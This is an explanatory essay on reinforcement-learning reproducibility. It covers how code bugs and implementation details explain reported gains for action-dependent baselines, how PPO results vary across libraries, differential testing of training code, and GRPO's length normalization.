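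Neither study reproduces the 2017 account, in which the clipped objective explains PPO's lead, but it is still in use. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the original paper to say that PPO matches or exceeds TRPO on common benchmarks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more careful, warning that PPO only discourages large changes in the ratio on sampled actions, and that training can still fail if the rewards are badly scaled or the program makes too many passes over old data.

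## Action-dependent baselines: gains that came from code departing from the paper

Engstrom and colleagues found steps in PPO's code that its paper left out or barely described. With action-dependent baselines, the code did something different from the method in the paper. In 2016 and 2017, three groups claimed they could make the policy gradient less noisy, without adding bias, by letting the baseline depend on the action as well as the state. Their methods were Q-Prop, the Stein control variate and LAX. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found that on standard robot tasks, learned action-dependent baselines reduced noise no more than baselines that depend only on the state. They traced the reported gains to choices in the code. Four of the six researchers had also co-written the Q-Prop paper.

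### Why an action-dependent baseline needs a correction term

A baseline that depends only on the state adds no bias, because it cancels out in the average over actions. If the subtracted amount φ(s, a) differs between actions, it no longer cancels. The subtraction then removes, on average, the gradient of the policy's mean φ, and the program has to add it back:

$$\hat g = \left(\hat A - \phi(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \mid s}\left[\phi(s,a)\right]$$

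The second term is the correction term. In the earlier example, the policy picks with equal probability between two actions worth 101 and 99 points. If φ predicts both scores exactly, the first term is zero for every sample, so the correction term supplies the whole gradient, and the policy would never change without it. If p is the probability of the better action, the mean score is 101p + 99(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the logistic parameter is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the correction term gives the correct gradient, 0.5, with no noise.

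With only a few possible actions, the program can compute the correction by summing over them. A robot's motor forces are continuous, so the three methods have to compute it differently. *Q-Prop* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) makes φ a linear function of the action, so that its mean depends only on the policy's mean action. The slope comes from a critic, a network that predicts the return from a given state and action, which is trained on data from earlier policies as well as the current one.

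Liu, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Optimization with Stein Control Variate*, and Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, allow φ to be a neural network. They write the action as the policy's mean plus its standard deviation times a random number, then differentiate φ through the action with the random number held fixed. The two groups independently reached very similar estimators. Liu and colleagues derived theirs from Stein's identity, a result in statistics, which gave the method its name. Grathwohl and colleagues called theirs LAX.

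The mathematics is sound, and *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) still presents an estimator of this kind as unbiased. But the proof assumes that φ doesn't depend on the samples it is applied to, and that both terms keep their proper weights. Q-Prop and the Stein method also both start from the generalized advantage estimator, which already has some bias from errors in the value function, so "unbiased" here means only that they add no further bias.

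### What the three papers reported

On HalfCheetah, Q-Prop reached an average reward of 4,000 with about a tenth of the samples that TRPO needed. On Humanoid, it passed 2,500 points after 14,750 episodes, while TRPO's best score in 30,000 episodes was 918. But TRPO reached the target on Hopper slightly sooner. Gu and colleagues credited Q-Prop's gains to lower variance.

Liu and colleagues combined their baseline with PPO. After 10 million steps on Humanoid, their best version scored 3,847 ± 249, against 2,207 ± 554 for PPO with only a value function. These averages cover three seeds, so they are quite uncertain, but the gap is large. Grathwohl and colleagues used smaller tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, and reported "drastically reduced variance" and faster learning.

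### How much noise the action accounts for

To see how much an action-dependent baseline could help even in principle, Tucker and colleagues split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Sigma = {} & \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{\tau \mid s,a}\left(\hat A(s,a,\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right)\right]}_{\Sigma_\tau} \\
& + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a \mid s}\left(\left(\hat A(s,a)-\phi(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right)\right]}_{\Sigma_a} \\
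& + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{s}\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \mid s}\left[\hat A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]\right)}_{\Sigma_s}
\end{aligned}$$

Here τ is everything that happens after the action, and Â(s, a) is the advantage estimate averaged over all the ways the episode could continue. Σ_τ is the noise from observing only one continuation, Σ_a is the noise from trying only one action in each state, and Σ_s is the noise from visiting a limited number of states.

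The baseline appears only in Σ_a. A perfect action-dependent baseline, with φ(s, a) = Â(s, a), reduces that term to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. A good state-dependent baseline already removes much of Σ_a, so making the baseline depend on the action as well can remove only the rest.

A simple example shows how small the remainder can be. Suppose the action is one number drawn from a normal distribution, and the expected return rises linearly with it. Let e be the change in expected return when the action shifts by one standard deviation, and let n be the standard deviation of the return due to later events. If the value function is the baseline, then for the gradient with respect to the policy's mean, Σ_a is 2(e/n)² times Σ_τ. If e is 1 point and n is 10 points, Σ_a is 2% of Σ_τ, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would reduce the number of samples needed by only about 2%.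 If e is also 10 points, Σ_a is twice Σ_τ, and the same baseline would remove about two-thirds of the variance. The first case seems closer to the robot tasks, because one motor command usually has little effect on the return of an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

Tucker and colleagues first measured the three parts on a task where they could calculate most of the quantities almost exactly. A point mass moves in a plane and has 100 steps to reach the centre and stay there. Using the value function as a state-dependent baseline greatly reduced Σ_a. The remaining Σ_a was much smaller than Σ_τ, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference to the total variance.

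Humanoid has no such formulas. The researchers trained a policy with TRPO and, at different stages of training, drew several actions and continuations from the same state to estimate each part. They compared ideal baselines with the ones that a network learned. The result for the ideal baselines depended on how the program estimated advantages:

- With plain discounted returns, Σ_τ was so large that even the ideal action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped.
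- With the generalized advantage estimator, Σ_τ was smaller, and the ideal action-dependent baseline would have reduced the total noise compared with a state-dependent one.

The learned baselines did not achieve that reduction. With the generalized advantage estimator, the curves for Σ_a overlapped whether the program used a learned state-dependent baseline, a learned action-dependent baseline or no additional baseline, and the same was true on HalfCheetah. An action-dependent baseline could have helped on these tasks, but the networks didn't learn φ accurately enough. Tucker and colleagues also found that errors in the learned value function and state-dependent baseline added far more noise than action dependence could have removed.

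### Q-Prop: dividing one term and not the other

If the new baselines didn't reduce noise, lower noise could not explain the higher scores. Tucker and colleagues therefore read the public code for all three methods. Where the code departed from a method's paper, they changed it to match and retrained. The gain depended on the departure if the score then fell to that of the comparison method, but not if the gain remained. Unlike an ablation, which removes part of a method, this test keeps the whole method and corrects the code. Auditors can use it on other training programs.

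In the Q-Prop paper's pseudocode, the program centers the learning signal Â − φ by subtracting its mean. The code also divided the signal by its standard deviation in the batch, which is common practice in policy-gradient programs. But it did not divide the correction term:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\left(\hat A - \phi(s,a) - \hat\mu\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \mid s}\left[\phi(s,a)\right]$$

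Here μ̂ and σ̂ are the batch mean and standard deviation of Â − φ. If we treat them as constants, the estimate has the average

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\,g + \left(1-\frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\right)\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a)\right]$$

where g is the gradient that the unmodified method estimates. When σ̂ is 1, the average is g and there is no added bias. When σ̂ is 10, g has a weight of only 10%, and the critic's gradient has the other 90%. The critic's gradient is much less noisy but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. A noisier learning signal raises σ̂ and so shifts more weight to the critic. Without anyone having planned it, the program traded noise for bias and adjusted the trade to each batch.

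In 2017, Gu and several co-authors proposed a deliberate version of this trade, called interpolated policy gradient, in which the user chooses the weight. According to Tucker and colleagues, its code had the same partial division, so the actual weight differed from the chosen one by a factor of σ̂.

To make Q-Prop match its paper, they divided the correction term by σ̂ as well. Dividing the whole estimate by one number doesn't change its direction, and TRPO's update gets its length from the KL limit, so this version should behave like one with no division at all. They ran it alongside the original code and TRPO, with 10 seeds each:

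| Task | Original Q-Prop code | Q-Prop with both terms divided |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | better than TRPO | similar to TRPO |
| Humanoid | better than TRPO | similar to TRPO |
| CartPole (discrete actions) | almost the same as TRPO | almost the same as TRPO |

Q-Prop is the clearest of the three cases. Its two versions differ by one division, and the gain disappears on both robot tasks when the code matches the paper.

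### The Stein method: a weak comparison and a reused batch

Liu and colleagues reported that their baselines reduced the gradient's variance, in some cases by six orders of magnitude. Reductions that large conflict with the measurements on Humanoid and HalfCheetah. Tucker and colleagues attribute the reported reductions to a poorly fitted value function in the comparison method.

The generalized advantage estimator already subtracts the value function's predictions. When these are accurate, the advantages average about zero in each state, so programs usually add no further state-dependent baseline. If the value function is undertrained, a large offset remains. For example, if the advantages vary by about 1 point but are all 1,000 points too high, the offset multiplies the variance by roughly a million. Any baseline that learns the offset will remove it, whether or not the baseline depends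 on the action. When Tucker and colleagues added a state-dependent baseline to the published code, it reduced the variance about as much as the action-dependent one.

The code also fitted φ to the current batch and then used it to compute the gradient from the same batch. This breaks the assumption behind the proof, because φ depends on the sampled returns. In the extreme case, a large network memorizes every advantage in the batch. The learning signal Â − φ is then zero for every sample, and the update consists only of the correction term, which depends on how φ happens to slope at the memorized points. Stopping the fit early or using a smaller network limits the bias but doesn't remove it.

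Liu and colleagues disclose in their experiments section that reusing the batch introduces a small theoretical bias, and in an appendix they test a version that fits φ to data from earlier iterations. That version didn't improve the results on Hopper and Walker2d, which they attribute to stopping the fit early enough to avoid overfitting. Their test was a reasonable way to check whether the bias was hurting the results, but it could not show whether the bias was producing the gain.

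Tucker and colleagues compared the original biased code with two versions that update the policy before refitting the baseline, so that no sample affects its own baseline. They ran the comparison on HalfCheetah and Humanoid with five seeds. One of the new versions used a state-dependent baseline and the other an action-dependent one, and they performed equally well. The original biased code beat both on Humanoid, but the biased versions were unstable on HalfCheetah.

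Another variant still reused the batch but estimated the correction term from newly sampled actions, instead of reweighting the actions in the batch as the original code does. New samples should have made the estimate less noisy, but performance got worse. The researchers conclude that φ had overfitted to the current batch.

This experiment is less conclusive than the one on Q-Prop because it didn't test the reused batch with a baseline that depended only on the state. We can't tell whether reusing the batch alone would have helped on Humanoid. Tuning may also have contributed to the original result, since Liu and colleagues chose among three learning rates and five training lengths for φ, settings that ordinary PPO doesn't have.

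### LAX: two errors in the continuous-control code

The LAX code had two errors. It used a different advantage estimator for LAX than for the comparison method, so the two programs differed in more than the baseline. For the variance plots, it measured the variance of a gradient estimator that neither method used. When Tucker and colleagues corrected both errors and ran the two methods on the pendulum task with five seeds, LAX was no better than a state-dependent baseline.

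In their revised paper, Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge a bug and say the results come from corrected code. They still report that LAX solves the pendulum task in fewer episodes than the comparison method, so the two groups disagree. Unequal tuning may explain the disagreement. Grathwohl and colleagues report trying 24 combinations of settings for LAX and 9 for the comparison method, then keeping the combination for each method that solved the task fastest on average over five seeds. Neither paper tests this explanation.

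The errors affected only the experiments with continuous actions. The paper's other experiments, including those with discrete actions, use separate code, and Tucker and colleagues do not object to them.

Readers could not have detected these departures from the papers' formulas or scores. Tucker and colleagues say that their study would have been impossible without the released code, and two of the Stein method's authors helped them understand it. A fourth action-dependent method, by Wu and colleagues, had no public code when Tucker and colleagues submitted their paper, so they could not check it in the same way. Publishing code exposed the first three groups to scrutiny that the fourth did not face, which gives researchers a reason to withhold their code.

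### Useful bias, decisive actions and a better value function

The accidental bias raised Q-Prop's scores on both robots and the Stein method's score on Humanoid, and Tucker and colleagues recommend studying the implementation choices behind it further. But the original explanation, that lower noise had produced Q-Prop's gain, was wrong. Researchers who believed it would try to make φ more accurate, while the experiments suggest that they should study how much weight to give the critic.

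The negative result may not hold for every task. Tucker and colleagues expect action-dependent baselines to help where one action can decide the outcome, as in Cliffworld, a simple task in which a wrong step sends the agent over a cliff. They did not test this. In the linear example above, Σ_a grows with the square of the action's effect, so a few decisive actions could make it the largest part of the variance. A network would still have to learn φ well enough to get the benefit.

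On the robot tasks, improving the value function worked better. Episodes there end after at most 1,000 steps, but an ordinary value function sees only the robot's state and doesn't know how much time remains. It has to give the same prediction for the same pose at step 10 and step 990, although far less reward is still to come at step 990. Tucker and colleagues had the network produce two numbers, an average future reward r̂ and an offset V′, and combined them with the remaining time:

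$$\hat V(s_t) = D_t\,\hat r(s_t) + \hat V'(s_t), \qquad D_t = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}$$

T is the maximum episode length, and D_t is the discounted time left. With γ = 0.99, D_t is about 100 at the start of a 1,000-step episode and about 9.6 with ten steps left, so the prediction falls as time runs out even if the robot's pose stays the same.

TRPO with this "horizon-aware" value function scored higher over five seeds on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid than ordinary TRPO and than TRPO with either kind of additional learned baseline. It also compared favorably with the older approach of giving the network the time as an input. When the researchers repeated the variance measurements with this value function on Humanoid and HalfCheetah, the curves for the learned state-dependent and action-dependent baselines still overlapped, so action dependence still showed no clear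 advantage.

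## Which PPO details matter, and how much they differ between libraries

Researchers who compare a new method with TRPO or PPO often take the older method from a public library and assume that one version is as good as another. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested this assumption on three public versions of TRPO: the original code, the version in the academic toolkit rllab, and the version in OpenAI's Baselines library. They trained all three with the same settings for two million steps, using five seeds for each. The table shows average final scores with standard errors.

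| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

On Hopper, OpenAI's version did as well as the original, and rllab's scored about half as much. On HalfCheetah, OpenAI's version scored about a tenth as much as the original, a gap of roughly six standard errors. The programs differ in several ways, such as the optimizer that fits the value function, but these scores don't show which difference is responsible. Scores on HalfCheetah also varied among three versions of DDPG, another method for robot control, from 1,573 to 4,198.

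According to Henderson and colleagues, the PPO paper compared PPO with OpenAI's version of TRPO. In their own HalfCheetah runs, PPO scored 2,201 ± 323, almost 2,000 points more than OpenAI's TRPO but only 262 more than the original TRPO code, a gap of less than one standard error. On Hopper, PPO had no clear lead over either version. These runs were twice as long as those in the PPO paper, so we can't tell how its comparison would have come out with the original TRPO code. But on HalfCheetah, a researcher's choice of TRPO code could have made PPO look either much better than TRPO or only about as good.

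Settings that suit one program can make another perform badly. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units and everything else unchanged. The average KL divergence of an update was about 34 times higher with the larger network, although the clipping range was the same.

In the same paper, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of those splits will show large differences by chance, so this example shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do.

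### The 37 details needed to reproduce PPO

The official PPO code has also changed over time. OpenAI published it in July 2017, rewrote it that November and kept revising it until January 2020. The ICLR Blog Track checklist collects the scores of three versions, on two Atari video games and two robot tasks:

| Version of OpenAI's PPO | Breakout | BeamRider | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
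| 2017 paper | 275 | 1,590 | about 2,250 | about 1,750 |
| 2018 benchmarks | 114 | 1,299 | 2,316 | 1,669 |
| January 2020 | 409 | 2,628 | 2,449 | 2,149 |

Between versions of the official PPO, the scores on the robot tasks changed little compared with the noise. On Breakout, the score fell by more than half and then more than tripled. A paper that reports results for "the official PPO" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the version.

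"The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" uses the January 2020 version of PPO in OpenAI Baselines as its reference and lists the details needed to rebuild it from scratch: 13 for every task, nine for Atari games, nine for robotics tasks, five for networks with memory, and one for games in which the policy picks several actions at once. Not all of these are implementation details in the strict sense, because the list includes PPO's clipped objective.

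Many of the Atari details change the game the policy plays. For example, the program repeats each action for four frames, treats the loss of a life as the end of the game, and replaces every reward with +1, 0 or −1, so a 10-point target counts as much as a 100-point one. It also presses the fire button at the start of games that don't begin without it, though nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI seems to know where this step came from. Finally, the program divides pixel values by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1. In the checklist's experiments, leaving this out made the KL divergence explode at the first update.

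The rebuilt program closely matched the original in scores and in other measurements, such as the value function's error. Its core version is a single file of 322 lines. Because the study included no ablations, it shows that the 37 details are enough to reproduce PPO, but not how many are necessary.

"The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" also gives some quick tests for a PPO implementation. Every probability ratio should be exactly 1 on the first minibatch of an update. If any isn't, the code isn't reproducing the probabilities it used when acting. A working Atari version should also score about 400 on Breakout, which the post reports many public versions fail to do.

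*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, lists more than 20 details of PPO with human feedback, where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. One is the need to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network and would make PPO's probability ratios differ from 1 from the start.

### More than 50 choices in one program

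Andrychowicz and colleagues built a single program with more than 50 implementation choices as options, to find out which ones matter. They first confirmed that, with OpenAI's settings, the program performed about as well as the PPO paper reports. They then varied the choices one group at a time, across eight groups. For the group on loss functions, they drew 2,000 random configurations for each of five robot tasks and trained each configuration with three seeds. This produced 30,000 of the study's more than 250,000 agents.

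The researchers scored each configuration by its average reward over the whole of training, which favors fast learners, and took the median of the three seeds. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores of all configurations that used it. This is roughly the score to expect from trying 20 random settings of the group's other choices and keeping the best, since the best of 20 random draws beats about 95% of all configurations on average.

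Ranking options by the 95th percentile can give a different order from ranking them by the mean. Suppose option A scores 3,000 with a tenth of the settings and 0 with the rest, while option B always scores 1,000. B has the higher mean (1,000 against 300), but A has the higher 95th percentile (3,000 against 1,000). The percentile is more useful for someone who is willing to tune.

| Choice | Effect on the 95th percentile |
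|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights in the policy's last layer | 66% higher on Humanoid |
| Observation normalization | crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Value normalization | crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, slightly helpful on Hopper and Ant, harmful on Walker2d |
| Learning-rate annealing | 15% higher on Ant, very small gains on three other tasks |
| Gradient clipping | small gain |
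| Advantage normalization per minibatch | little effect |
| Observation clipping | little sign of a benefit |
| Value clipping | harmful at every threshold |

The policy's last layer outputs the average action. If its weights start out 100 times smaller, the average action starts close to zero in every state. The initial standard deviation of the actions also matters, and 0.5 worked best on every task except Hopper. These tasks accept actions between −1 and 1. A normal distribution centred on zero falls outside that range in 32% of draws with a standard deviation of 1, but only 5% with 0.5.

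OpenAI's code already multiplies the last layer's weights by 0.01, and Andrychowicz and colleagues note that papers rarely mention how they initialize the policy. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier found that orthogonal initialization helped PPO, but in OpenAI's code it comes with a scaling factor for each layer. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that, apart from the last layer's scaling, most ways of drawing the starting weights performed about equally well. The benefit therefore probably came from the last layer's small weights, and orthogonality may have contributed little.

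The effect of value normalization is harder to explain. The program tracks the mean and standard deviation of the value function's target returns, trains the network on rescaled returns, and converts its outputs back to the original scale. This should make training easier, so the worse performance on Walker2d is surprising. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that normalization changes how fast the value function learns, but they aren't sure.

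The loss also conflicts with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that reward scaling, a related step, helped on Walker2d. One possible reason is that Andrychowicz and colleagues switched off value clipping for this experiment. Value clipping is too tight when returns are large, so rescaling could help only a program that clips values. They varied value clipping in a different group of choices, so they could not detect this interaction.

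The fixed settings may also matter. The standard configuration ran 256 copies of the environment for eight steps each per update, so the advantage estimates relied heavily on the value function. Value normalization might matter less in a program that runs one copy for 2,048 steps, as OpenAI's code does on robot tasks.

The two large studies also disagree about activation functions. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the hyperbolic tangent worked best and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked worst. Henderson and colleagues usually got the best scores with ReLU or a variant of it. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time and left the others at their defaults, so the results may differ because the surrounding settings did. I would not assume that either ranking carries over to a new program without testing it.

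Some details turned out not to matter. OpenAI's unusual constant in the Adam optimizer can in theory halve a parameter's step, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found no difference between the values they tried.

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that every form of advantage normalization improved PPO's performance but also made it more sensitive to its other settings. A detail with both effects could leave the 95th percentile unchanged, because the best scores rise but good settings become rarer.

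Normalizing advantages can do harm when training language models. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) removes this step from PPO and reports about the same reward in training and better results on AIME 2025, competition mathematics problems kept for validation. Once the policy solves nearly all its training problems, the remaining advantages are small and mostly estimation noise. Normalization divides them by their standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.01 makes them 100 times larger.

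### The loss function mattered too

Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared PPO's clipped objective with five other losses, and the results count against the view that only the details matter. PPO did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. When they chose the best settings for each loss separately, PPO still led on Humanoid and Ant, the two hardest tasks, and was among the best on the other three.

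The plain policy gradient and V-trace, which weights the gradient by a capped probability ratio, did worst on every task. Both have trouble when training reuses the same data several times, because the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. The other losses all limit that movement in some way, and Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that doing so is crucial for learning from limited data.

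The comparison somewhat favours PPO. Most settings outside the group stayed close to OpenAI's defaults for PPO, so the other losses were tested in a setup designed for PPO. V-MPO, one of those losses, also ran without its usual KL constraint. However, OpenAI had not tuned those defaults for Humanoid or Ant, where PPO's lead was most robust. The researchers warn against concluding that any loss is better in general.

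TRPO was not among the six losses, so the result doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues. Limiting how far the policy moves could matter a great deal even if clipping and TRPO's constraint limit it about equally well.

### How to compare programs whose results are random

Henderson and colleagues compared whole programs, an approach software engineers call differential testing. The tester gives the same input to two programs that should do the same thing and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. This is useful for training code because nobody knows in advance what score a correct version of PPO should reach. The test doesn't show which program is at fault, and it misses any mistake that both programs share.

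Training programs are hard to compare because even a single program gives different scores on different runs. To remove this randomness, the ICLR Blog Track checklist recommends giving both programs the same seed and comparing their observations, actions and predictions step by step until they diverge. Its writers found a bug in their own code this way. The method works only if both programs draw their random numbers in the same order, which is rarely true of two independent libraries.

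Rounding can also make correct programs give different results. To find bugs despite this in training that runs across many processors, *TTrace* (2025) compares intermediate numbers with those of a simpler reference program. It calculates how large a difference rounding could cause, so larger differences point to a bug. It detected 11 known bugs and three new ones, none of which had produced an error message, in Megatron-LM, a widely used library for training language models.

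The alternative is to keep the randomness and compare many runs of each program. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, did this for PPO. The input was a set of games and settings, matched across the libraries, and the output was the average reward over the last 100 training episodes. To make the games comparable, they rescaled each result:

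$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's reward} - \text{reward from random play}}{\text{human's reward} - \text{reward from random play}}$$

If random play earns 200 points, a professional human tester earns 1,200 and the agent earns 1,700, the agent's human-normalized score is 1.5. A normalized score above 1 counts as superhuman.

The researchers trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games. Five runs give little information about one game, but all the games together provide 280 runs per library. To measure the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew five runs with replacement from each game's five, pooled them across games and recalculated the result. Drawing within each game keeps all the games equally represented, and the spread of the recalculated results gives a confidence interval.

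Hundal and colleagues also estimated how often a run from one library beats a run from another on the same game. If library X scores 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and library Y scores 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17, X wins 15 of the 25 pairings, so the estimate is 0.6. They averaged this over all the games and called X better only if the confidence interval excluded 0.5 and its upper end exceeded 0.75. The second condition screens out differences that are real but too small to matter.

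An average over runs can hide large differences between them. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that PPO's scores on some robot tasks form two clusters, one for runs that succeed and one for runs that do much worse. The mean falls between the clusters, so it isn't typical of either group.

### Five PPO libraries on 56 games

Hundal and colleagues tested OpenAI Baselines, which contains the original PPO code, and four popular libraries: Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. Half of the runs in Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL were superhuman, compared with fewer than 15% in RLlib and Tianshou. Each of the first three outperformed both RLlib and Tianshou by the researchers' criteria, and the three performed similarly to one another overall.

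These groups are consistent with the history of the code. According to the ICLR Blog Track checklist, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL set out to closely match the implementation details of OpenAI's final version. The three libraries that agreed are therefore the original and two careful copies, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the original is correct.

Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository, which Hundal and colleagues had followed. The library can do much better, scoring about 400 on Breakout in its own benchmark. But for users who start from the example, the effect is the same as a bug. RLlib's low scores remain unexplained.

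The three strong libraries performed similarly overall but differed significantly on nine games. Hundal and colleagues found that Baselines allowed longer episodes than the other two, which stopped each game after 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play at 60 frames per second. The limit came from the library that supplies the games, not from the PPO code. Hundal and colleagues then gave Baselines the same limit and reran the training. In the table, a p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if all three libraries had the same true average.

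| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with limit | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | < 0.0001 | 0.092 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | < 0.0001 | 0.107 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 0.009 | 0.996 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
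| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | 0.0003 | 0.036 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

The limit explains the results in the first three games. On Atlantis, part of the effect may not come from learning, because a longer game gives the same policy more time to collect points.

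Hundal and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the discrepancies. The libraries clip gradients with different functions, and Baselines averages gradients over several processes. The discrepancies remained when they retrained without gradient clipping in all three libraries, and when they retrained without the averaging in Baselines. After they reported the remaining differences, developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested two more possible causes, value clipping and the handling of time limits, but nobody has yet shown by retraining that these explain the discrepancies in the other six games.

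Some of those six results may be due to chance. With 56 games and a threshold of 0.05, about three would appear significant even if the libraries were identical. A strict correction for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0009. Four games are significant at that threshold before the change to the episode limit, and only Chopper Command is afterwards. In that game, Baselines scores less than a fifth as much as the other two libraries, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

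The whole study took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. Testing individual functions would take less GPU time and locate a fault more precisely, but libraries divide the work among their functions differently, so many functions have no counterpart to test against. Using one of the standard small subsets of Atari games would also save time, but Hundal and colleagues calculate that these subsets would have missed six of the nine discrepancies.

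### Changing the library changed two of three conclusions

Differences between libraries matter most when they affect researchers' conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study, led by Riashat Islam, that recommended settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah. They kept the settings but used the Stable Baselines3 version of DDPG, running each option five times.

| Setting | 2017 study | With Stable Baselines3 |
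|---|---|---|
| Network size | layers of 400 and 300 units are best | level with two layers of 100 |
| Reward scale | no rescaling is best | no clear difference |
| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

Hundal and colleagues say that two of the three outcomes flipped, but in both cases the original winner only tied with an alternative. With only five runs per option, the experiments could also have missed a modest advantage. The result still undermines the recommendations, because someone who followed them with a different library might get no benefit.

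Hundal and colleagues identified 23 papers that treat different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable, 16 of them from two major conferences in 2023. Some used different libraries' implementations of the same algorithm in different parts of an experiment, so the change of library could account for small differences between the parts.

Researchers have also begun to apply differential testing to language models. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compares entire learning curves from separate programs written to the same specification. Such a test needs a precise specification, and the name of an algorithm is often not precise enough. *Rollout Cards* (2026) points out that TRL, a popular library for training language models, offers five incompatible variants of GRPO in a single configuration file, so two papers that report training "with GRPO" may have used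 different losses.

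## GRPO: how normalizing the loss affects response length and accuracy

Two GRPO programs can differ only in what they divide the loss by. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its 2024 *DeepSeekMath* paper and later used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked examples. The model's answers kept getting longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign that its reasoning was developing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for part of this growth in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, which reduces the penalty on long wrong answers. They found the same division in PPO code, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

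### The GRPO objective

For each question q, the old policy writes a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G. A grader gives each answer a reward r_i, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each answer with its own group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group's mean is the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need PPO's value function. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Let c_{i,t} be PPO's clipped term for token t of answer i, computed with that advantage, and let n_i be the number of tokens in the answer. In the version that Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, use, the program averages over each answer's tokens and then over the group:

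$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\left(c_{i,t} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)\right)$$

The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. Many later programs drop it by setting β to 0.

If one of eight answers is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

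The mean includes the answer's own reward, although a baseline is not supposed to depend on the action. Liu and colleagues show that including it only multiplies the advantage by (G − 1)/G, compared with using the mean of the other G − 1 answers. With eight answers the factor is 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

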